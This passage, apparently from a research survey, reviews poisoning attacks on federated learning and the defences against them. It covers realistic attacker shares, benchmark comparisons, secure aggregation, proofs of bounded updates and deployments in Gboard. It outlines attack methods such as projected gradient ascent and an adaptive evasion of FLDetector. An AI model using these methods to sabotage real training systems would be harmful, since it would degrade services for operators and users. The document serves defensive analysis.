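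### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences rely on new sources of trust. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first rounds of training are free of attackers. During these "safe rounds", the server groups updates by direction and takes the largest dense group as typical. It fits a normal distribution to that group's similarity scores, using their mean and variance. After the safe rounds, it accepts only updates whose scores fit that distribution.

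GShield improved accuracy on the class under attack by 43% to 65%, but this is weak evidence of how well it would stop availability attacks. The attackers in its threat model relabel one class as another and then train as usual. They do not try to lower overall accuracy or adjust their updates to match the server's profile. Adaptive attackers could behave honestly during the safe rounds and later choose the most harmful update whose score still looks typical. Assuming safe rounds is plausible for a group of hospitals that know each other, but much less so for an app that anyone can install.

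Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume instead that the server knows a few clients, at least two, to be honest. Their defence also expects attackers to behave well in some rounds and badly in others, so it doesn't need to know how many are active:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and reduces each update to its position along them.
2. It clusters these points by density, using distances between the known honest clients to decide how close neighbours must be.
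3. It uses the known honest clients to identify the good cluster, which can work even if most updates are malicious.
4. A small generator model creates artificial points around the edge of that cluster. They act as bridges to honest clients that lie a little apart.
5. The server clusters the real and artificial points again, and averages the real updates in the good cluster.

EnCAgg addresses two weaknesses of older filters, which often discard a fixed number of clients even when nobody attacks and tend to drop honest clients with unusual data. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news recommendation dataset, and found that it outperformed the defences they compared it with at both low and high shares of malicious clients.

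Under their threat model, however, the attackers do not know the aggregation rule, which excludes adaptive attacks by definition. An obvious one would exploit the weakness of DnC by keeping the push smaller than the chance variation among honest clients. The push would then not be among the two directions of greatest variance, so the first step would remove all trace of it, and the malicious updates would land near the middle of the honest cluster. In the earlier example with 50 clients and a million parameters, the push could still exceed 300σ.

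## Re-tests at realistic scale and under common conditions

Most simulated attackers so far controlled 10% to 25% of the clients. In 2022, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who had designed several of the strongest attacks, tested how much damage far smaller groups could do, working with Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage of Google. Other researchers kept the number of attackers high but changed the datasets, the training method or how they split data between clients. Many of the original results changed a great deal.

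### The price of a fifth of all phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attack on Gboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 20% of its clients would control 200 million phones. The researchers estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so the phones alone would cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to break through each phone's operating system protections to send false updates.

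An attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and Android's checks for tampered devices, and would need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app whose training tasks change often. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with such a network and such engineers could profit more from using them for other crimes, such as bank fraud or ransomware.

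They conclude that a model poisoner could realistically control up to about 0.01% of clients. A data poisoner doesn't have to break into the phone's software, so they set that attacker's limit at 0.1%. For Gboard, these limits are 100,000 and a million phones. The limits are informed guesses based on published surveys and discussions among experts at a Google workshop.

The argument is much weaker for small apps. If an app has 10,000 users, 0.01% is one phone and 20% is 2,000 phones, which would cost $50,000. A company that wanted to sabotage a small competitor could afford that. In a system with a million genuine phones, PoisonedFL would need 200,000 fake clients. If these were real phones, they would cost $5 million, which is expensive but not impossible. Fake clients running on emulators would cost less, if the server accepted them.

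### One malicious client in 200 rounds

When few clients are malicious, most rounds contain none of them. The table shows what happens if the server picks 50 clients at random in each round.

| Malicious share of all clients | Average number in a round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5%, or one in 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5%, or one in 20 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 20% | 10 | Practically all |

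With 20% malicious clients, the server would select only honest clients about once in 70,000 rounds. These attackers can push the model in the same direction in almost every round, but an attacker with 0.01% of clients gets only two or three chances in 500 rounds.

These figures depend on the size of the round. A server that picks 5,000 clients, the upper end of the range given in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, would pick at least one malicious client in 39% of rounds even if only 0.01% of clients were malicious. A filter that limits each client's influence would make one malicious client among 5,000 nearly harmless, but a plain average has no such limit.

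In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about a server that picks 10 of 100 clients. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients picked in 99% of rounds. The exact figure is 69, because the server can't pick the same client twice in a round. They add that a client has a 0.001% chance of being picked five rounds in a row.

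That second calculation makes attacks look harder than they are, because the attacker doesn't need the same client to be selected every round. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, there is about a 13% chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues consider it practical for 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious. That share is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning, so even researchers who criticise unrealistic tests disagree widely about what is realistic.

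### Projected gradient ascent

A weak attack would make any defence look good, so Shejwalkar and colleagues designed a stronger one, called projected gradient ascent (PGA). In each round, the malicious clients do the following:

1. They start from the current model and train it in reverse, moving the parameters in the direction that raises the error on clean data.
2. They subtract the current model from the result to get an update, and scale it to the average length of the honest updates they can compute from their own data.
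3. They multiply this update by different numbers, run a copy of the server's filter on each version, and send the one that moves the filter's output furthest from the honest average.

Step 3 differs for some filters. Against Multi-Krum, the attackers use the largest multiple at which the filter still selects all the malicious updates. Against norm bounding, they scale the update to exactly the permitted length.

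The tailored attacks from 2021 also searched for the best length, but chose among three preset directions. PGA computes its direction from the model's errors, so it should do more harm over the same distance.

The data poisoning attacks build on label flipping. In one version, the attackers train their own model and give each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. They also adjust the number of false examples, since a client that trains on more of them sends a longer and more harmful update. Against a plain average, each malicious client used up to 50,000 examples on CIFAR-10, while an honest client had about 50. Multi-Krum rejects these long updates. On FEMNIST, where honest clients had about 24 examples each, it accepted most malicious updates only when the attackers used about ten examples.

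### At most one point with a filter

The largest test used FEMNIST. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided the handwriting of its 3,400 people into 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. They also used 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, with 25 per round. (Since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, the CIFAR-10 simulation presumably drew attackers at random in each round.)

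With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point when the number of attackers was realistic. In most settings, this was still true when 1% of clients were malicious. At that level, 22% to 39% of rounds contain an attacker, so the absence of attackers does not fully explain the filters' success.

Small malicious updates can also add up over many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore ran training for 5,000 rounds with model poisoners making up 0.1% of clients, who would appear between 125 and 250 times. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost less than 5 points. That loss is small for such a long attack, though some phone apps train for this many rounds.

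Apart from this long run, norm bounding did as well as the more complicated filters. Even when 10% of FEMNIST clients were malicious, the attacks did more damage under the trimmed mean than under norm bounding. Norm bounding also takes far less computation. With 5,000 clients and a million parameters, it takes about 5 billion operations per round, while Multi-Krum takes on the order of 25 trillion.

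Norm bounding works here because attackers with a share α of the clients can move the average by at most α times the bound. Cutting their share from 20% to 0.01% makes this limit 2,000 times smaller. The result is therefore consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that norm bounding failed on CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients were malicious.

Some filters do more harm than the attacks they are meant to stop. The table shows accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients and no attackers.

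| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| DnC | 86.1% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Without any filter, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on this dataset by 3.7 points. Using Krum to prevent that would lower it by about 40 points.

### Conflicting figures without a filter

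Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that a plain average is robust enough for training on phones. Their evidence for this is less convincing, partly because the paper gives two different sets of figures for FEMNIST.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, according to the introduction | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| FEMNIST, according to the results section | 82.3% | About 77% | About 80% |
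| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The two accounts of FEMNIST differ even on which attack did more harm. The introduction's version seems more plausible, since model poisoning also did more harm on the other two datasets. The paper also later calls data poisoning on this scale negligible, which fits a loss of 2 points better than a loss of 5. But the loss from model poisoning could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

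The paper treats a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as serious, so by its standard a loss of 9 or 10 points is serious too.

Shejwalkar and colleagues count only the model's best round, so their figures also leave out much of the damage. They write that once the server picks a single malicious client, its enormous update stops the model from learning anything more. The accuracy in the table is therefore roughly what the model had reached before the server first picked a malicious client. In a FEMNIST run of 500 rounds, there is a 92% chance that the server picks one at some point, which leaves the final model useless.

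Chen and colleagues recommend a different measure, the average accuracy over the last tenth of training and how much it varies. By that measure, plain averaging would fail in most of these runs. It would do even worse with 5,000 clients per round, because the first malicious client would usually appear within the first few rounds, before the model had learned much. Shejwalkar and colleagues did find that this attack was more harmful when each round included more clients.

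An operator could keep backups and reject absurdly large updates. But norm bounding handles such updates with almost no overhead, so there is little reason to go without it.

### Fake phones, hostile hospitals and insiders

The realistic limits on attackers assume that each malicious client is a real phone. If an attacker can pass off thousands of emulators as phones, the cost argument no longer applies. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that production systems already guard against this with device attestation, in which a phone proves that its software is genuine and unmodified. They argue that a company that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning.

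That is sensible advice, but it makes the model's safety depend on attestation as well as on the filter. The results therefore apply only to systems whose attestation works, and the study did not test how often attestation fails.

Another objection is that in a small group of organisations, such as ten hospitals, one hostile member is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that hospitals and banks sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. A model poisoner would also have to stay inside an organisation's systems throughout training, whereas a data thief can leave quickly.

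They therefore tested only data poisoning in this setting. The customers or patients of 50 organisations supplied false data, either spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few. The false data had a negligible effect, even with a plain average, because there was far more honest data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues offer no experiment to support their case against model poisoning in cross-silo learning. A contract may deter a dishonest member, but it doesn't stop an outsider from breaking into an honest member's systems. It also doesn't prevent faulty software from sending harmful updates without any attacker, which they acknowledge can happen.

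A third possibility is an insider who can change the app itself and could turn a large share of its clients malicious at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such a person could probably take over the server too, in which case no filter would help. This argument is convincing for the app's own developers but less so for an outside company whose code the app includes, because that company might be able to change the app on every phone without access to the server.

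### Easy datasets and weak attacks

Testing with unrealistic numbers of attackers exaggerates the vulnerability of federated learning, but other common experimental choices make defences look better than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six such choices. It builds on a shorter 2023 paper by some of the same researchers.

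| Choice | Share of papers | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on MNIST | About 30% | The task is so easy that attacks do little harm |
| IID data | About 50% | Honest updates are unusually similar, so malicious ones stand out |
| One gradient per client per round | About 40% | Training takes more rounds, which gives attackers more time |
| No cross-device test | 76% | The defence may not work when clients rarely return |
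| Simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping | About 40% | Real attackers may adapt to the defence |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | A good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly |

The third choice, using single gradients, works against the defence because it makes attacks stronger. In one earlier study that did this, the Fang attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When Khan and colleagues let clients take several training steps per round, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this to 96%.

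They then measured how much the dataset matters, using the trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients. The same attack lowered accuracy by one or two points on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would have made the trimmed mean look nearly perfect.

Two ways of making data non-IID also gave very different results. Fang and colleagues put clients into groups and gave each group extra examples of one class, so clients in the same group have similar data. All clients have about the same number of examples. A Dirichlet split instead draws each client's mix of classes at random. Clients then have different numbers of examples, and many have none from some classes, as in real collections such as FEMNIST. The table shows the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

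| How the data differ between clients | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, slight differences | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, large differences | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, moderate differences | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, large differences | 86% | 59% |

Accuracy in the last case fell to 51% under the tailored attack from 2021. With the same filter and dataset, accuracy therefore fell by 5 to 35 points, depending on the split and the attack.

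The performance of FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are hard to predict from their earlier ones, depended even more on the dataset. It identified every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with no false alarms, but missed all of them on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues explain that honest people's handwriting varies so much that malicious updates are hard to tell from honest ones.

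They also designed an adaptive attack on FLDetector. Each malicious client computes the same prediction of its next update as the server will, then adds a harmful perturbation whose length equals the average prediction error. In all but one of the combinations they tested, FLDetector missed at least some attackers, and it often removed honest clients instead.

A third defence, FedRecover, tries to repair a model after an attack. The server stores every update from the original training and uses them to estimate what training without the malicious clients would have produced, so honest clients don't have to repeat all their work. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%, but on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it fell 11 and 19 points short. The stored updates for MNIST alone took about 200 gigabytes. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining from scratch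 with the same amount of communication reached about 80%.

### Language data from 342,000 people

Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging on a much larger dataset, the posts of 342,477 users of the programming website Stack Overflow. Each user was a client, and the server picked 50 per round for 1,500 rounds. The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean more than 60,000 hijacked devices, but had no effect when fewer than 2% were.

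This supports the view that a small attacker can do little, but it can't show that a plain average is safe. With 2% malicious clients, about 64% of rounds would contain at least one, and a single client can ruin an average. The attackers may have sent much smaller updates than they could have. The server also applied the average through Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size, and this may have reduced the damage.

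The contrast with the 2022 study fits this explanation. There, attackers who sent enormous updates harmed a plain average even at 0.01%.

### Rankings in 2,040 settings

Researchers rarely test defences under the same conditions. Raj P V and colleagues say that differences in datasets, data splits and attack settings make published methods hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out in *SoK* that Li, Ngai and Voigt's 2023 experimental comparison of filters covered only model poisoning. Their own benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with IID and non-IID data and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

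The table gives accuracy averaged over eight model poisoning attacks. "Single" means each client sends one gradient per round, and "several" means each client takes several training steps before sending an update.

| Aggregation rule | MNIST, non-IID, single | CIFAR-10, IID, single | CIFAR-10, non-IID, single | CIFAR-10, non-IID, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
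| Krum | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Median | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Norm bounding | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| DnC | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

A small change in the set-up can reverse a comparison. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum did 5 points worse than a plain average when clients sent single gradients, but 15 points better when they took several steps. DnC was the best rule in the last column, but the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all beat it in the column before.

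Norm bounding, the median and FLTrust each beat the plain average in all four columns. FLTrust had the best record overall, but it needs trusted data on the server, and in this benchmark those data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. The benchmark also did not include PoisonedFL, which defeated FLTrust in tests by PoisonedFL's designers.

Across all four MNIST settings, the plain average reached a mean accuracy of 62.4%, compared with between 56% and 60% for Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and the geometric median. An attacker who knew that the server used a plain average could have reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Most of the attacks in the benchmark, however, are designed to get past filters and use modest updates, which do little damage to a plain average. The ranking therefore shows how defences perform against a fixed collection of attacks and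 is weak evidence of how they would perform against attackers who adapt to each one.

The ranking of attacks also changed. On MNIST, inner product manipulation, Min-Sum and *A Little Is Enough* did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, random noise (50.3% average accuracy) was slightly more harmful than the Fang attack (50.5%) and much more harmful than Min-Max (65.7%).

This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who count random noise among the weak attacks. But an average over 17 defences gives a lot of weight to those that fail badly. Zhang and colleagues note that crude attacks can cause large errors in defences that search for outliers without using robust statistics such as the median. A filter that removes long updates would easily stop the same attack. Both findings suggest that defences should be tested against crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

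Tuning explains some of the differences. FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients with suspiciously similar updates, crashed on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the dataset. Bucketing came last on both datasets, with 38.5% and 41.1%, although it had raised accuracy in its designers' tests. This may be because Zhang and colleagues combined it with Krum, and the proof for that combination holds only when there are very few attackers. When Khan and colleagues repeated the FedRecover experiments, they could not reach the published accuracy with the published learning rate, so they used one ten times as large.

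### Averaging when only the labels are false

An attacker who only changes labels usually can't send updates large enough to ruin a plain average, so a filter may do more harm than the attack.

Suppose ten honest clients have conflicting data. Six send 1 and four send −1, so the correct average is 0.2. An eleventh client has false labels, and honest training on them produces −1. The plain average of all eleven is 0.09, which is only 0.11 too low. The median is 1, which is 0.8 too high, because with only two distinct values the median equals the one the majority sent.

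The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows the same pattern in one of its settings. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, averaged over seven data-poisoning attacks.

| Aggregation rule | IID, single | Non-IID, single | Non-IID, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.2% | 94.7% | 83.6% |
| Norm bounding | 95.5% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8% | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.4% | 81.6% | 94.8% |
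| Krum | 94.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Median | 95.4% | 74.9% | 92.1% |

The server's choice of aggregation rule hardly mattered with IID data. With non-IID data, the plain average beat Krum and the median by about 20 points when clients sent single gradients, but it lost to both when clients took several local steps.

Only one of the seven attacks is label flipping, which changes labels to one the attacker chooses. The other six are backdoors, which try to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the middle column mainly shows how much accuracy the filters lose by discarding honest clients with unusual data. Some of the backdoor attacks enlarge their updates, which probably explains why the plain average did worse in the last column.

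Label flipping did little damage on its own. It lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2 to 7 points, averaged over all the defences. With single gradients on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, so a filter could recover very little.

Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest limiting how many examples each client may train on, a simpler protection against false data. In their tests, data poisoning had a negligible effect under every filter when there were realistically few attackers and each used at most 100 times as many examples as an honest client. The app can enforce such a limit on the phone because a data poisoner, unlike a model poisoner, does not control the software.

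## Evidence from deployed systems, physical testbeds and practitioners

Google, Apple and Meta train models on their users' devices, and groups of hospitals and banks train models together. These systems could provide the most direct evidence about availability attacks, but their operators publish far more about privacy than about poisoning. Their papers show how production systems combine updates and what an attacker could do to them. Researchers have also surveyed practitioners about attacks on machine learning in general.

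### Systems in use

Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions in Gboard, text selection on Android and suggested replies to messages, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Apple has used it for speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. Other groups have built systems for medical records held by several hospitals and for detecting payment fraud across banks.

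In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that deployed applications used only plain averaging to aggregate updates. Chen and colleagues compared 14 platforms for building federated systems, nine from industry and five from universities. All of them offer federated averaging, and 11, including WeBank's FATE, list no defence against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, and two of those also offer Bulyan. Both filters lowered accuracy in the earlier test without attackers. A company can add its own filter to any of these platforms, so the comparison doesn't show which defences finished products use.

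Some operators now limit malicious updates as a side effect of protecting privacy. They use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person. Operators achieve it by clipping each client's contribution to a fixed maximum length and adding random noise to the total. This clipping is norm bounding, which did about as well as more complicated filters when attackers were few. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models trained with differential privacy.

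For a recent English model, the noise in any given direction was at least five times as large as the biggest contribution one phone could make in a round. But noise mostly cancels out over many rounds, so the protection against attackers comes from the clipping.

Operators also rely on keeping fake phones out. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that device attestation already does this in production. Daly, Eichner and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Shejwalkar paper, describe verifying which code runs on a phone as possible but difficult, and list mutual attestation between phones and servers as a goal for 2025 and later. The two papers don't quite contradict each other, because checking that a phone is genuine is easier than checking which code produced its update. Only the second check would stop an attacker who modifies the training software on a genuine phone.

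### Why attacks might go unreported

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that research on AI security is extensive but documented incidents in working systems are relatively few. A lack of reported availability attacks on federated learning would be weak evidence that nobody has tried them.

One reason is how incidents get recorded. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, the largest with more than 16,600 entries (counts updated to July 2026). Seven of the nine cover AI security, usually alongside other subjects such as ethical problems, but most draw on media articles instead of reports from the organisations affected. Journalists are unlikely to hear about small drops in accuracy, such as a keyboard predicting words slightly less well.

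Such a case might not count as an incident under Bieringer and colleagues' definition, which requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A three-point loss in a phone app's accuracy would rarely qualify.

The operator may not notice a slightly degraded model either. Google compared its recent English model for Gboard with the old one on 3.5 million devices per group, measuring typing speed and how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. The new model did about as well as the old one while meeting a privacy limit three times as strict, which Google considered a success. If an attack had made the new model slightly worse, this test would not have revealed it, because Google had no unpoisoned version of the new model for comparison.

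*RoFL* takes the opposite view, that operators eventually detect untargeted attacks because they can see that accuracy isn't improving. This claim, like the similar one in NIST's taxonomy, is plausible only for large losses of accuracy.

### How secure aggregation blocks filters

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that individual updates can reveal private data. Secure aggregation hides the updates for this reason, but it also makes most update filters unusable.

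One version uses two servers run by organisations that don't share what they receive. Suppose a client wants to send the number 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so totals start again from 0 when they reach 101. The client picks a random number, such as 58, and sends it to one server. It sends 50 to the other, because 58 + 50 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Each share looks random on its own. Each server adds up the shares it received from all clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the clients' numbers.

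Google's version needs only one server. Each pair of phones agrees on random numbers. One phone adds them to its update and the other subtracts them, so they cancel out in the sum. Google has used an efficient form of this for Gboard, and it can handle models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round.

In the earlier example with seven clients, the server would obtain only the sum of the updates, −14.9. Two attackers might have sent −10 each, or all seven clients might have sent about −2.13. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the separate values. In principle, the clients could run one of these filters together under encryption, but *RoFL* describes the overhead as prohibitive.

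Because the server can't see the updates, each phone has to clip its own. Even clipping is then unreliable, since a model poisoner who controls the phone's software can skip it.

Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms do not offer secure aggregation, which would let the server filter updates. That count probably understates the conflict between encryption and filtering, because all seven industrial platforms meant for real deployments offer secure aggregation or another kind of encryption that can hide updates, though their users may not switch it on. Chen and colleagues also mention other obstacles to adopting defences, including complicated software and the need for more computation and infrastructure.

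### Proving that an update is short

*RoFL* adds norm bounding to single-server secure aggregation using zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else. Each client sends its hidden update with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the values without disclosing them, and a proof that the update's length is within the permitted limit. The server can also limit the largest single coordinate, which would stop an attacker from hiding one very large value among a million normal ones.

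Norm bounding suits this approach because each client can check its own update without access to the others. Krum and the median compare updates across clients, so no client could prove on its own that its update would pass.

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Apple, presents a more efficient proof for the two-server version. The proof has to deal with a loophole in modular arithmetic. Suppose that an update's squared length may be at most 10 and is computed modulo 101. An attacker can send the vector (10, 1), whose squared length is 100 + 1 = 101, and pass the check because 101 is 0 modulo 101.

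PINE catches this by multiplying each coordinate by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adding the results. For a permitted vector such as (3, 1), the total is always between −4 and 4. For (10, 1), it is at least 9 or at most −9, unless the first random number is 0. Repeating the test makes the attacker very unlikely to pass every time. The client only has to prove that a few totals are small, while earlier methods required proofs about every bit of every coordinate.

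The table shows how much extra data a client has to send, according to Rothblum and colleagues' calculations.

| Parameters in the model | Hidden update without a proof | Extra data with earlier proofs | Extra data with PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 kilobytes | More than 1,500% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 800 kilobytes | More than 1,500% | 3.2% |
| 1 million | 8 megabytes | More than 1,500% | 0.5% |
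| 10 million | 80 megabytes | More than 1,500% | 0.1% |

For a model with a million parameters, PINE's proof adds about 39 kilobytes instead of more than 120 megabytes. The calculations don't cover computing time. PINE needs two servers that don't collude, which *RoFL* describes as hard to achieve in practice.

An attacker can still send harmful updates within the bound. *No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs for a stricter filter, which compares each layer of a client's model with the previous global model. In the paper's tests on two datasets, the filter outperformed related schemes.

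They also point out that a malicious client can attack availability by sending inconsistent messages during secure aggregation, or by not responding. In their account, *RoFL* can detect this but can't identify the culprit, so the server has to repeat the round. An attacker who forced enough repeats could stall training without poisoning anything. Their own protocol identifies clients that send invalid shares, so the server can remove them.

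### Moving the training into secure hardware

Google has chosen a different solution for Gboard. Its new system uses trusted execution environments, which are processors that keep data hidden even from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running. Training works as follows:

1. Google publishes the programs that may process the data in a public log.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads them.
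3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs.
4. The program carries out all the training rounds and releases only models protected by differential privacy.

This no longer fits the original definition of federated learning, because the data leave the phone. In 2024, Google researchers proposed a new definition based on people's control over their data.

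Daly, Xiao and colleagues present the change as an improvement in privacy and efficiency and do not analyse poisoned uploads. But the change should also restrict attackers considerably, because clients no longer send updates and a malicious phone is therefore limited to data poisoning. The server's program also does the clipping, so an attacker can't skip it.

Since the program handles each person's data separately, it could also run Krum, the median or any other filter without showing Google individual updates. But the program's code is public, so attackers could read how such a filter worked. Google could keep some settings private by loading them while the program runs.

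The new system trained the English model in three weeks, compared with two months for the previous one. Its guarantees depend on the hardware, and current secure processors have known weaknesses. An attacker who bypassed the hardware's protections might learn private data or change the training.

Secure hardware can also go on the client's side. Intel's OpenFL lets the server check which code a client ran before accepting the update. This should prevent model poisoning but not data poisoning.

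### Real phones and real traffic data

Participation in Gboard's training differs from participation in simulations, where the server usually picks clients uniformly at random. Under the old system, Google trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point during training, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any.

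Selection also favored phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could therefore have kept its phones plugged in and on wi-fi all day, and 0.01% of the phones could have supplied more than 0.01% of the updates. The new system removes most of this advantage. It collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally often.

Time limits make some simulated attacks harder to carry out in practice. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who waits to see the honest updates depends on the slowest client and may then miss the deadline for its own upload. Attacks that need a lot of computation may also miss the deadline on a slow phone. Meta's system avoids strict deadlines by letting devices upload independently instead of waiting for a full group. This may give attackers more time, and it resembles the setting that PoiSAFL exploits.

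Some researchers have tested attacks on operational data. Zheng and Li used Telecom Italia records to train models that forecast mobile traffic, with base stations as the clients, in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*. The attack was simulated, so the experiment does not show whether anyone could take over a base station or get past the network's other protections.

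Their attackers don't cooperate and see only their own data and the global model. Each one reverses the last global update, adjusts the result to increase the forecasting error on its own data, and then multiplies it by a constant. Across the attacks and models tested, including some models trained centrally, the mean squared error rose by amounts ranging from 50% to almost unlimited. This doesn't mean that traffic forecasting is more fragile than image recognition, because a forecast's error has no upper limit, while a classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%.

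Zheng and Li also tested Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and a detector that flags updates of abnormal length. The detector did best overall against their model poisoning attack. This agrees with the results for norm bounding at realistic scale, although none of the attackers coordinated their updates.

One check designed for centralised training relies on the fact that mobile traffic rarely changes much from one moment to the next. The server removes the examples with the largest jumps. An ordinary federated server can't do this because it never sees the data. A program in secure hardware could, which may be a useful side effect of Google's new design.

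### What companies report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About 17% said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but many of their descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as data breaches. Only two described poisoning, and neither mentioned federated learning.

One of those two gave almost no detail. The other reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. The sabotage required no technical skill. A consortium of hospitals or banks could face the same problem if staff at one member resented the project.

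Another respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter let one family of malware dominate the training data, and the new model performed worse than the previous one. So even an operator who notices a loss of accuracy may struggle to tell an attack from a mistake.

Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data. That reason doesn't apply to federated learning on phones, where the data come from outsiders by design. Others doubted that anyone would be motivated to attack them, and that objection is harder to dismiss.

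A larger survey by some of the same researchers, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), compared companies' practices with the assumptions in research. Of the 271 practitioners surveyed, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data. Of 17 research papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and three assumed more. The survey used the share of data from public sources as a rough measure of what an attacker could alter, and at most 11% of respondents were in the 10% to 30% range.

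Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers can do more than is realistic. Their figures only partly support this, since up to 30% of respondents took a large share of their data from public sources. An attacker who needs to alter 10% of the data might succeed against these respondents, although no single attacker is likely to control all the public sources a company uses.

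The survey also asked how detectable attacks are, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. The survey therefore provides no evidence on whether companies would notice a poisoned model.

### Larger language models and open training runs

The language models that phones have helped to train are tiny by current standards. In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues wrote that, in practice, federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, mainly because phones have too little memory and computing power. Large general-purpose models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Google's new system trains models on servers, but it has so far handled only those with up to 10 million parameters. Larger models may require graphics processors and faster connections between the secure machines.

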